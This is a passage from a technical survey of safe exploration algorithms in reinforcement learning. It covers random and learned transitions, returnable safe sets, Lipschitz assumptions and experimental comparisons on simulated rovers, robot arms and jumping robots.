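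ES² has a test for when to stop mapping, but until that test passes, the rover still drives to the most uncertain expander, whether or not there is any reward in that direction. GoOSE's strength is choosing where to map, so combining the two seems an obvious next step.

### Later work

CoLSAFE-MDP, the 2026 algorithm by Murali and colleagues, is the most direct successor on known transitions, but it doesn't limit exploration to what the task requires. It has the same two stages as SNO-MDP, and its first stage ends only when the uncertainty is below a set limit throughout the pessimistic safe set. SafeMDP requires this only at the expanders. CoLSAFE-MDP may therefore take more measurements, but each one needs much less computation because local averages replace the Gaussian process. This suits a robot that can take measurements easily as it drives. Murali and colleagues also prove that the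 agent reaches a near-optimal policy in finite time.

Two papers extend goal-directed exploration beyond a single agent on a grid. In *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) study several agents that spread out to cover an unknown density, which serves as the reward, while learning which places are safe. They prove that the agents achieve near-optimal coverage in finite time. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) replace the grid with continuous motion and demonstrate their method on a model of a car.

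*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) applies GoOSE's two sets to a controller's settings, where the constraint is a minimum level of performance. In one illustration, the goal is still outside the pessimistic set after five samples. The algorithm reaches the goal by the fifteenth sample and finds the maximum by the twenty-eighth.

### What the agent still has to be given

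Long-term planning with an unknown reward on a known graph includes a large part of reinforcement learning. The agent starts without knowing what is valuable and learns a policy that takes distant rewards into account. It can be optimistic about reward because a wrong guess leads only to a detour. It can also be optimistic about safety when choosing a target, because it enters the target only after certifying that it is safe.

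All of these calculations rely on the transition function f. GoOSE uses it to find paths to a target through ground the rover has never visited, and ES² uses it to check whether a plan would leave the certified set. Shinde and colleagues extend the goal-directed approach to random transitions, but their agent still knows the transition probabilities. If the agent must also learn f, even its route back to the safe set is uncertain. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) therefore accepts a policy only if it is safe and returns to the safe set under every dynamics model consistent with the data.

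## When known transitions are random

A rover on loose ground does not always end up where it steers. If the probability of each possible next state is known for every state s and action a, the safety function q is still the only unknown. The known graph is the special case in which, for every state and action, one next state has probability 1.

### From a path to a policy

On a known graph with deterministic transitions, the agent can plan its return path before it enters a state, for example "C to D, then D to A", and follow it without checking where it is. With random transitions, a move can take the agent off this path, and the next planned action may be wrong for its new state. If a return path has ten moves and each succeeds with a probability of 90%, the agent completes it as planned only 35% of the time. Otherwise, its safety depends on states that are not on the path. The agent therefore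 needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state it might reach.

The policy also has to keep the agent in states where it has a safe action. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) defines a robust controlled invariant set as one in which every state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a state in the set. An agent inside can therefore stay there forever, whatever the random outcomes of its actions. In the seven-state example, {A, B} is such a set because A leads to B and B leads to A.

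The agent must also be able to return to where it was, because otherwise it could get trapped in a safe set, such as the level floor of a crater. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* had already tied safety to ergodicity, the property that a suitable policy can eventually reach any state from any other.

### Return and arrival

Shinde and colleagues combine these requirements in an algorithm called Safe Stochastic Explorer. A state joins the safe set if it meets three conditions:

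- Immediate safety: q(s) ≥ h, which the agent certifies from its limits on q, as before.
- Safe stochastic return: the agent can get back to the current safe set with probability 1 without leaving the certified states.
- Safe stochastic arrival: the agent can reach the state from the current safe set without risking a landing in any state that fails the other two conditions.

Let S be the current safe set and Z the set of certified states. The return operator is

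r(S, Z) = S ∪ {s in Z : some action in s has P(next state in S) > 0 and P(next state in Z) = 1}.

The action must have some chance of making progress and no chance of leaving Z. As on the known graph, the program applies the operator to its own result until the set stops growing.

The result can still contain states without a guaranteed way back, because the operator checks that a slip would land the agent in a certified state but not that the agent could return from there. The program therefore repeats the whole calculation with the result in place of Z. Each pass removes the states from which the agent cannot make progress without risking a slip into a state that an earlier pass removed. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set R is the returnable set.

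Every state in R has a series of moves that leads back to S if each move succeeds. A slip cannot take the agent out of R, so the agent can always try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p > 0, the probability of k failures in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. The return may still take a long time. A rover that has to climb ten squares, with a 50% chance of sliding back to the bottom on each move, needs 2,046 moves on average.

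(The definition by Shinde and colleagues asks for a fixed sequence of actions that leads back with probability 1. Their operator finds a suitable action for each state, which is less restrictive and fits an agent that can see where it has landed.)

The arrival operator adds the states that the agent can enter:

m(S, R) = S ∪ {s in R : some action in some state of S has P(next state = s) > 0 and P(next state in R) = 1}.

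The program also repeats this step until nothing changes, which gives the new pessimistic safe set. The agent can always stay inside this set because when a state joins, every state its return action could lead to joins as well, since that action cannot leave R. Requiring every intermediate state to be in R also fixes the oversight in GoOSE's reach formula, which allowed a route through an uncertified state.

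### Slips on the seven-state graph

The seven-state example starts with the safe set {A, B}. E is a trap because its only edge leads to X, the one uncertified state. The table shows what happens if one move can slip.

| Possible slip | Returnable states | New safe set |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, D |
| the move from B to C may end in D | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, C, D |
| the move from B to C may end in E | A, B, C, D, F | A, B |
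| the move from C to D may end in E | A, B, D, F | A, B |

A slip from B into D does no harm, because the agent can return from D. If the move can end in E instead, the agent must not attempt it. The agent could still return from C and D, but it has no other way to reach them, so it loses access to both.

The last row shows why the program needs the outer repetition. In the first pass, C passes the return test because its only move can reach D and otherwise ends in E, which is certified. E fails because its only move leads to X. In the second pass, E is no longer in the set, so C's move could leave the set, and C fails too. D can still return to A, but the only route to D runs through C.

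A one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into E rules out the move from B to C, just as a one-in-two chance does. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that the states from which the best policy reaches a target with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible.

On a grid, the outer repetition can remove a whole region. In the simulations by Shinde and colleagues, a rover that steers up lands on the square above or on one of the two squares diagonally above, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the rover finds a dead-end passage ten squares long and two wide, which opens onto a certified plain. Driving along the passage could put the rover into a side wall. Away from the closed end, it can safely drive across the passage, and drift may carry it one row closer to the exit. At the closed end, a move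 across could hit the end wall, so the first pass removes the last row. The second pass removes the next row, because a move across it could drift into the row already removed. After nine passes, only the row next to the plain remains. If the passage is three squares wide, the rover can drive along the middle, and the passes remove only the two corners at the closed end.

Researchers who verify probabilistic systems had already studied this calculation. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) defines the almost-sure reachability set as the states from which an agent can reach a target with probability 1. The returnable set also requires the agent to stay among certified states. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) computes such a set by repeatedly removing the states from which an adversary could push the agent into a bad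 one. It also gives an example, a chain of states, in which the number of rounds grows in proportion to the chain's length. Shinde and colleagues add the link to a safety function that the agent is still learning.

### Why small risks add up

A rule that tolerated small risks would let the agent use C and D, but the risk accumulates over repeated moves. If each move from B to C has a 0.1% probability of slipping into E, an agent that makes 1,000 such moves ends in the trap with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk below 5%, it would need a risk of no more than 0.005% per move.

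The accepted failure probability δ in the earlier guarantees covers all rounds together, so it does not build up from round to round. Slips are drawn anew at every move, but Safe Stochastic Explorer excludes any move that could end in a fatal slip, so random movement adds nothing to δ.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, warn that a controller can be very likely to be safe at each moment but still be unsafe over a long period. They propose controlling the probability of staying safe over the whole period ahead. This probability can be calculated in advance, so the controller only has to check how its next action would change it.

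Limiting the average damage is weaker still. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares it with limiting the damage in every run, using a small MDP in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward, but about a third of runs exceed 5 units of damage and 16% reach at least 10.

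The strict rule also forbids some risks that may be worth taking. An agent that needs to move from B to C only once, to collect something valuable, would run a total risk of 0.1%, which its owner might accept. Gao and colleagues prove that an agent can stay in a region forever with positive probability only if the region contains a smaller set in which it can stay with certainty. When the number of states is finite, this is because an agent without such a set always has at least some minimum chance of leaving the region within a certain number of moves, so it will eventually leave. A risky move can therefore be worthwhile as a way to reach such a set, but not if the agent would have to keep taking risks forever.

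Their main example is a robot on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. The robot can face four directions in each cell, which gives 64 states. When it drives forward, it moves as intended 80% of the time, drifts left 10% of the time and drifts right 10% of the time. One cell is a refuge that the robot never leaves once it enters. Their algorithm finds the states from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with at least 90% probability.

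For tasks of limited length, the agent can do without a refuge. In another example, a heating system keeps a room between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes with at least 98% probability. The disturbances are normally distributed and have no upper limit, so the temperature would eventually leave this range.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also require the robot to stay safe for a whole run with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1%, a policy that just meets this requirement still fails in about one run in 100, which is tolerable in a simulator, where they trained their humanoid robot and drone. Their guarantee during training also weakens with each policy update. If the estimates for each update may fail with a probability of 0.1%, the guarantee for 100 updates holds with a probability of at least 90%.

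### Tests with a drifting rover

Shinde and colleagues tested the grid version on eight simulated terrains with 80 random trials. The rover moved across a 20 by 20 area in steps of 0.25 and had to reach a goal without entering craters or other hazards. Each move had a 35% chance of ending on the intended square, and otherwise ended on one of the two diagonals. They compared their algorithm with GoOSE, which they modified to check the next intended square and replan if it looked unsafe.

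Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal in every trial without a violation. GoOSE reached it in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. GoOSE explored 564 states on average before a run ended, or about one violation per 870 states. This rate is close to the 0.1% in the example above, and it was enough to make most runs fail.

The result is convincing evidence that ignoring drift is dangerous, but GoOSE was a weak baseline because it checked the intended square, which the rover missed almost two times out of three. Shinde and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with another method designed for random transitions. 80 trials without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

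### Continuous motion

For a robot that can stop anywhere, tracking sets of states becomes impractical, so the continuous version drops the return condition. The robot should be safe at each step, but it can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues present this as a concession to computing time. It would be hard to avoid in any case, because they model the landing point with a normal distribution, which gives every place on the map some probability, including the unsafe ones. No action could then meet the condition of zero risk. (In the simulations, they cut off the noise at three standard deviations.)

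The arrival check also becomes less strict. The program combines the Gaussian process's predictions over all the places where the robot might land, approximates the result by a single normal distribution and compares its confidence limit with the threshold h. A small chance of landing somewhere unsafe can therefore pass the test. To protect the robot between two stopping points, the program raises h by L·d/2, where L is the maximum rate at which the slope changes and d is the longest possible step. If slopes change by at most 4° per metre and steps are one metre long, the margin is 2°.

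An optional setting, β scaling, trades safety for progress. Whenever the algorithm finds no target to explore, it reduces the number of standard deviations by 1%, to a minimum of 1.45, which is close to the number SafeMDP used on Mars terrain. The table shows results from 425 runs per method on the same eight terrains.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
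| GoOSE with β scaling | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer with β scaling | 88.5% | 9.9% |

Without β scaling, nearly 23% of Safe Stochastic Explorer's runs ended with neither success nor a violation. β scaling reduced this to under 2%, and most of the runs it changed became successes. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poor kernel settings. In a test with up to three times the noise variance, the standard version still had fewer violations than GoOSE but lost its lead in reaching the goal because it became too cautious.

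### Pushing unknown objects

The same method can model unknown physics as noise. Shinde and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to cross a table by pushing past containers that looked identical but weighed between 0.25 and 5 kg. Tipping a container by more than 18° was unsafe. Each container's reaction was unknown, so the program modelled the arm's movement as random, with a variance that the researchers chose. It kept a separate Gaussian process for each container, based on the arm's position relative to that container, and used the worst prediction.

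In 55 trials over 11 arrangements, a method based on GoOSE reached the other side in 36% and tipped a container too far in 51%. With an assumed noise variance of 0.000175, Safe Stochastic Explorer succeeded in 82% of trials and had violations in 4%. With a variance of 0.0002, it succeeded in 76% and had no violations. The difference in violations is only two trials, but the results fit the expectation that assuming more noise makes the robot more careful and less successful.

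A real robot arm with a spatula then crossed a table of Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam, in one easy and one hard arrangement, without tipping any can too far. It was compared only with an arm that moved straight to the goal and knocked cans over. The experiment shows that the method runs on real hardware, but it doesn't measure how safe the method is.

### How much the agent must know

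The paper's formal problem assumes that the agent knows the probability distribution of every transition, although the abstract describes exploring unknown environments. The grid version can use a weaker assumption. Its safe set depends only on which results are possible, so the engineer needs a complete list of them but can be wrong about their probabilities. (The program also uses the most likely result to plan routes, but an error there only wastes time.) Extra entries make the agent more cautious, but a missing one can be fatal, like a wrong edge on the known graph. For example, if the engineer overlooked the slip from B into E, the agent would use the move.

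The paper has no theorem about how much the agent will explore, and GoOSE's proof does not carry over directly. GoOSE subtracts the accuracy ε only in the optimistic test, while Shinde and colleagues also subtract it in the pessimistic test. In the previous section's example, with ε = 0.2 and an interval of [0.9, 1.05], the extra subtraction cuts the reach of the pessimistic test from 1.8 units to 1.4, while the optimistic test still reaches 1.7. If the agent stops measuring wherever the interval is narrower than 0.2, a target 1.6 units away could stay uncertain forever. Removing ε from the pessimistic test would fix this without affecting safety, as long as the limits on q are correct.

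## When the transitions must be learned

So far, the agent has always known where its actions could lead, either exactly or as a complete list of possible results. Without that knowledge, it has no graph to search for a way back. In the seven-state example, the agent at B may enter C only if it can certify the return path through D to A. But it can learn where the moves from C and D lead only by making them, so it would have to enter C before it could certify the return.

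The earlier methods solved a similar problem for the safety function q by assuming that q changes gradually. Methods for unknown transitions need the same kind of assumption so that the agent can draw conclusions about untried actions from those it has tried.

### Counting the unknowns

The terrain in SafeMDP's Mars test had 8,400 squares, so the agent had 8,400 heights to learn. If it also has to learn the transition function f, the four actions in each square add 33,600 transitions, each of which could lead to any of the 8,400 squares. If the transitions are deterministic and knowing one doesn't help predict another, the agent has to try all 33,600. If they are random, each is a probability distribution with 8,399 free values, so the agent has about 282 million numbers to estimate, and trying an action once is no longer enough to learn where it leads.

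Physical knowledge removes most of these possibilities. A slow rover can only end up on its own square or one of the eight around it, which leaves nine possible results per action. But one bad result is enough to lose the rover, so the agent has to rule out any such result before acting.

### A set of possible destinations

Bıyık and colleagues assume that transitions are deterministic and that the destination changes gradually. The same action taken in two nearby states leads to nearby states, and so do two similar actions taken in the same state:

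d(f(s, a), f(s′, a)) ≤ L_f · d(s, s′)

d(f(s, a), f(s, a′)) ≤ L_a · d(a, a′)

These Lipschitz constants apply to the transitions, whereas the L of the earlier sections limited q.

Suppose the agent once took action a′ in state s′ and arrived at s″. If it now takes action a in state s, it must arrive within L_f·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′) of s″. Every past transition gives a limit like this, and the states that satisfy all of them are the possible results of the new action.

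A state joins the safe set if it has at least one action whose possible results are all in the safe set. The program repeats this step until nothing changes. The agent doesn't need to know which result will occur, because it can get back from any of them. It may try a new action only if all of that action's possible results are safe.

"Safe" here means only that the agent can return to the seed, so the method has no separate safety function. It also has no failure probability δ, since the agent is certain to be able to return if the constants are valid. Constants that are larger than necessary are still valid, but they enlarge the sets of possible results.

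### Three constants on a line

The size of the constant matters a great deal. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on from left to right, and the safe set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. The agent knows every move within this set, including that moving left from 4 leads to 3. Observing one action gives no information about another, so only earlier moves to the left help to predict what moving left from 5 would do.

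| L_f | Possible results of moving left from 5 | Possible results of moving left from 6 | Certified at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 | every state to the right |
| 1.5 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 6 | state 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 | none |

With a constant of 1, state 5 passes, then state 6 passes because state 5 has joined, and so on along the whole line, before the agent moves again.

With 1.5, moving left from 6 might leave the agent in 6. Since transitions are deterministic, it would then stay there however often it repeated the move. But the agent can go to 5 and test the move there. If moving left from 5 leads to 4, the same move from 6 must lead to 3, 4 or 5, and state 6 joins the safe set. The agent continues this way, adding one state to the safe set per test.

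With a constant of 2, the agent cannot exclude a wall that blocks the move left from 5 and leaves it in 5. The same move from 4 leads to 3, so the destinations would differ by 2 for states only 1 apart, and 2 is the smallest constant that allows this. The agent can find out whether the wall exists only by going to 5, which the rule forbids. It has nothing left to learn inside the safe set, so an agent that cannot exclude such a wall can never leave its seed on this line.

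If the line has no walls, the true constant is 1. An estimate of 1.5 adds one test per state, and an estimate of 2 ends exploration. The estimate can be further off when actions have larger effects. If moving left took the agent two states at a time, state 5 would pass with any constant below 3.

### Two jumping robots

The agent also has to decide which action to try next. Bıyık and colleagues measure its uncertainty by adding up the number of possible results for each action in each state. The agent picks the untried action with the largest expected reduction in this total per step, including the steps needed to reach the action's state along known transitions. To calculate the expected reduction, it treats all possible results of an action as equally likely.

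The method was tested on two simulated robots that jump along a line. In Muddy Jumper, the ground is dry up to 3 units from the centre, then gets muddier, and beyond 9 units the robot cannot move. In Hilly Jumper, the robot jumps at most 0.3 units at a time, and the slopes far from the centre are too steep for it to return.

Random jumps soon left the first robot stuck in the mud. They did not harm the second robot, because its jumps were short and the nearer slopes pushed it back towards the centre. Another strategy, which always chose the action expected to enlarge the safe set most, started well. On the hills, however, it got stuck near the first boundary after reaching 6.2 units on one side and only 1.7 on the other, and it stayed there until the run ended after 2,000 actions. Reducing uncertainty worked best in both tests, although on the hills no method found the whole safe set within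 600 actions.

These tests show that the rule can work under easy conditions. Both robots move in one dimension, and the researchers could calculate valid constants from the equations of their own terrain. The constant for Muddy Jumper was 3, which was workable because the robot could jump up to 12 units. In more dimensions, the boundary of the safe set contains exponentially more states, and the agent has to explore all of it.

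### Where exploration has to stop

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far this kind of exploration can go. Here the agent knows which states satisfy q(s) ≥ h, and only the deterministic transitions are unknown. An uncertain model lists the possible results of every action in every state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible result is a state for which the zone also includes an action. An agent that takes only these actions can stay safe forever, as in a robust controlled invariant set, but here an action has several possible results because the agent doesn't know the transitions, not because they are random.

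The zone and the model limit each other. A shorter list of possible results allows a larger zone, and a larger zone provides more data to shorten the list. The algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every action in the zone, then remove every possible result that the data rule out.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. If a round changes neither, the two are in equilibrium, and the agent cannot safely explore further without stronger assumptions. With finitely many states and actions, they reach equilibrium after a finite number of rounds. The equilibrium zone may still be much smaller than the zone an agent that fully knew f could use.

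They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary. Once the zone is as large as the current model allows, the agent can enlarge it only by ruling out at least one possible result of an action outside the zone. But all its data come from inside. If the agent can infer nothing from these data about actions outside, the zone can never grow.

SEE does not require that the agent be able to return from a state it visits. On the line with a constant of 2, it would accept state 5 as long as q(5) ≥ h, since an agent stuck in a safe state comes to no harm. But an agent stuck there could not carry out the second step, so the method assumes that each run can start in any state. This assumption is reasonable for a pendulum on a laboratory bench but not for a rover.

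The second step is also hard to compute. The agent can remove a possible result if no function with the given Lipschitz constant fits both that result and the rest of the model. Checking this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in manageable time as the problem grows. SEE uses a simpler test that compares two actions at a time. This test misses some removable results, which makes the agent more cautious but never less safe. Even this test can take time proportional to N³M³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the number of possible results for each. For the Mars map with nine results per action, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

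The experiments ran SEE on three small control problems, and it never violated a constraint. In the first, the agent speeds up or slows down an object on a line, with 1,271 states and five actions. SEE found the entire largest zone in eight rounds. It found 96% of the largest zone for a simple vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum, either because safe exploration cannot go further or because the simpler test removed too little.

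For the object on a line, Yang and colleagues also varied the Lipschitz constant that they gave the algorithm.

| Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 10% added two rounds, while one of 16% almost prevented exploration, much as on the line of states. The agent's starting knowledge mattered just as much. Reducing the radius around the resting point within which it had an exact model from 2 to 1 cut the share from 100% to 0.4%.

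They advise starting with a constant that is too high and lowering it until exploration works, but never below the true value. They also suggest estimating the constant from existing data. An engineer who does not know the true value cannot tell when to stop lowering the constant, and data from the safe region cannot rule out a sudden change outside it.

### Learning the physics of a machine

Control engineers had already studied unknown dynamics in machines that move continuously. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) splits f into a known physical model and an unknown error, which the agent learns with a Gaussian process. The agent must bring the machine to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and always be able to recover.

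Instead of searching for return paths, the method uses a Lyapunov function v(s), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A machine's energy is often a good candidate. Suppose the policy lowers v at every state in the region where v(s) ≤ c, except at the goal. An agent that starts in this region, called a region of attraction, then never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. The agent therefore only has to check one step ahead from each state, which requires an upper bound on v after the step but not the exact destination.

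For example, let v(s) = s² and the goal be 0. At s = 2, v is 4. If the model limits the next state to between 1.2 and 1.8, v falls to at most 3.24, so the state passes. At s = 3, v is 9. If the next state could be anywhere between 2.2 and 3.2, v could rise to 10.24, so the state fails. More data from inside the region may narrow this range until the state passes. The program tests only a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to add a margin for the states in between. It then adjusts the policy to make the region as large as possible.

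Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one. In a simulation, their algorithm improved a policy for an upright pendulum without letting it fall. The agent needs a policy that already works close to the goal, which plays the role of the safe seed. The theory also assumes that a suitable Lyapunov function is given and that the machine's movements are deterministic.

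### Probably getting home

If transitions are random as well as unknown, the agent needs repeated trials to learn what an action does. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel describe the agent's knowledge as a belief, a probability distribution over the transition functions it considers possible. They call a policy safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability accounts for both the randomness of the moves and the agent's uncertainty about f.

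The agent has to choose its way home without knowing the true transition function. Suppose the way home from B is left under half of the possible functions and right under the other half, and the wrong choice is fatal. A way home exists under every possible function, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Average probabilities can also be misleading. Suppose the move home either always works or never works, with a 50% chance of each. The agent then has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. But a planner that uses the average treats every attempt as a new 50% chance, so it calculates that the agent will eventually get home if it keeps trying.

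Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the probability of getting home. Their method plans with the average transitions but subtracts a penalty for every action with an uncertain result. Suppose a move home either always works or never works, and the agent believes with probability p that it works. The bound is then 2p − 1, so if p is 80%, the bound is 60%. In this case the method doubles the estimated probability of failure. This caution rules out some policies that are safe enough.

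Tests of the method used a simulated area of Mars, two kilometres by one, divided into 5,000 squares. Each run had 15,000 steps. In the table, information is the reduction in the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map.

| Required probability of getting home | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
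| no requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that used average transitions without the penalty did just as badly, even with a required safety probability of 98%. Accepting a 30% risk instead of 2% yielded almost five times as much information, but few rover owners would accept that risk. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. At 5.9 seconds per step, planning for a whole run takes about a day.

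The guarantee is an average over the agent's belief, so it is only as reliable as the agent's initial belief. The tests also covered only a special case of unknown transitions, in which the agent knew how the heights determine whether a move succeeds and was uncertain only about the heights.

### Practising on something similar

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops the assumption that the transition rule is known. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. If the ropes behave the same way, every step on the low rope also gives information about the high one.

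The agent starts with a list of analogies, each of which specifies, for two state-action pairs, which results correspond to each other and how much their probabilities can differ in total. For example, three metres along the low rope might correspond to three metres along the high one, with no difference in probability. The agent also knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It has to learn which of the other actions lead to a state where every action is dangerous, as when a walker has lost his balance but not yet fallen.

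As in the previous section, safety depends on a complete list of possible results. To obtain this list from trials, the agent must know a minimum probability τ for every possible result. If τ is 5%, the chance of missing a given possible result in 100 trials is at most 0.6%. Without a known minimum, there could always be a rarer result that the trials haven't revealed.

The analogies must also be close enough. Roderick and colleagues assume that each safe action just outside the known safe set has a way back on which every action resembles some action inside the set to within τ/4. Any result with a probability of at least τ under an action on the way back then has a probability of at least ¾τ under the similar action inside the set, so the agent will see it with enough practice. This is a strong assumption, but if suitable analogies are missing, the agent stops expanding its safe set and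 stays safe.

The algorithm, ASE (Analogous Safe-state Exploration), is goal-directed in the same way as GoOSE. The agent plans an optimistic route to the goal and follows it if the route lies within the safe set. Otherwise, it takes safe actions from which it could learn whether the next untried action on the route is safe.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. In all but a limited number of steps, its policy is also within ε of the best safe policy. This limit is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/τ and similar quantities, but it is huge. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires at least around 100 million trials of each action, ignoring constant factors. They say that they did not aim for a tight limit.

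ASE was tested on a grid of five islands surrounded by danger and on a platform game with sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump makes a fall unavoidable. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each algorithm reached.

| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
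| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

The other three algorithms also used the analogies, but only to learn faster, which did not make them safe. Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to the safe set avoided all unsafe states, but they still took far more poor actions than ASE before learning a good policy.

In both tests, the researchers supplied correct analogies. In the game, for example, the same action had similar effects anywhere on ice. An incorrect analogy would be as dangerous as a Lipschitz constant that is too small. For example, firm ground and a thin crust over soft sand may look like the same type of surface to a rover.

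### Certifying whole manoeuvres

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies random motion in continuous time, such as that of a drone in turbulent wind. The agent judges complete manoeuvres, each described by a few numbers, such as the directions of two successive pushes. It starts with at least one manoeuvre it knows is safe and learns how the drone's position is distributed over time under other manoeuvres. The paper describes the same circularity, in which the agent needs data to learn this distribution but needs the distribution to determine which data it may safely collect.

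The method avoids this circularity by assuming that similar manoeuvres produce similar distributions. After repeating a manoeuvre many times, the agent estimates the probability of being in the safe region at each moment and the probability of ending in a region from which the system can reset to its starting position. This reset region replaces the return path. A kernel method, similar to a Gaussian process, extends both estimates to untried manoeuvres. The agent then chooses the most uncertain manoeuvre for which the lower limits on both probabilities are high enough.

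The theorem guarantees that every chosen manoeuvre meets both requirements with high probability, and that exploration ends once the uncertainty is below a chosen level η. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the number of manoeuvres N grows at most like 1/η³, but the agent must run each one about N³ times. Halving η can therefore require 8 times as many manoeuvres and 512 times as many runs of each.

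The safety requirement applies to each moment separately. If it is set at 90%, up to a tenth of runs may be outside the safe region at any given moment, and more than a tenth may leave it at some point. This may be acceptable for an investment portfolio, which is one of the paper's examples, but not for a single expensive drone.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of exploration and compared predicted with actual safety probabilities for random manoeuvres. With a 90% safety requirement, the mean squared error was 0.70, or a typical error of about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.37 with a 50% requirement and 0.002 with none. The cautious agent had tried few manoeuvres, and the method predicts values near zero far from its data, so most of these errors were probably underestimates of safety. Still, the agent had learned almost nothing about most manoeuvres. The paper does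 not analyse how large the certified set becomes, so its guarantee of accuracy could apply to very few manoeuvres.

### Can unknown transitions become unknown safety?

Whether a rover can climb a particular slope is a question about transitions, but SafeMDP's Mars test turned it into one about q by assuming flat ground. Perhaps an agent could treat every unknown transition this way and use SafeMDP unchanged, without the extra machinery.

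This works if every move either leads where the flat map shows or is unsafe. The agent makes only moves certified as safe, and the map is correct for these, so its return paths exist. The map is wrong about where moves on steep slopes lead, but this doesn't matter because the agent never attempts them.

The recoding also works for the tests by Moldovan and Abbeel. In their simpler grid world, a move fails if the next square is more than one level higher, and the agent stays where it is. Since the agent knows this rule, learning the heights is the same as learning the transitions.

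The recoding fails when a move may take the agent to a state other than the intended one. In the seven-state example, suppose an untried action at B leads to either C or E. Both states are certified, so the agent cannot learn from measuring q whether the action leads into the trap.

The engineer could give the action its own safety value, high if the agent can return from the destination and low if it cannot, but this new safety function would still contain everything the agent did not know about f. The value depends on every edge along the way back, and the agent has no instrument to measure it from a distance. It also lacks the gradual change that made q learnable. It can jump between neighbouring squares, because two moves with almost the same destination may end on opposite sides of a crater's rim.

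Another option is to make the unknown transition function part of the state. Each state then consists of a position and one of the possible transition functions, and the transitions between these larger states are known. But the agent observes only its position, so it does not know which state it is in and cannot search the graph for a path from there. For the Mars terrain, the number of possible deterministic transition functions has more than 130,000 digits.

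An engineer can sometimes make destinations predictable by setting a stricter threshold. According to the design figures that Moldovan and Abbeel used, the Mars Science Laboratory is stable on slopes of up to 45° but may slip when it climbs more than 5°. With a 5° limit, the flat map would be correct for almost every permitted climb, but the rover could no longer use the slopes between 5° and 25° that SafeMDP allowed. A stricter limit helps only if the rover measures the property that causes the slipping.

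## What no agent can learn safely without further help

Every method in the previous section needed some link between tried and untried actions, such as a Lipschitz constant, a list of analogies or a prior belief. Without one, no agent can explore safely, however much it computes first. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small problem called "Heaven or Hell".

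### Heaven or Hell

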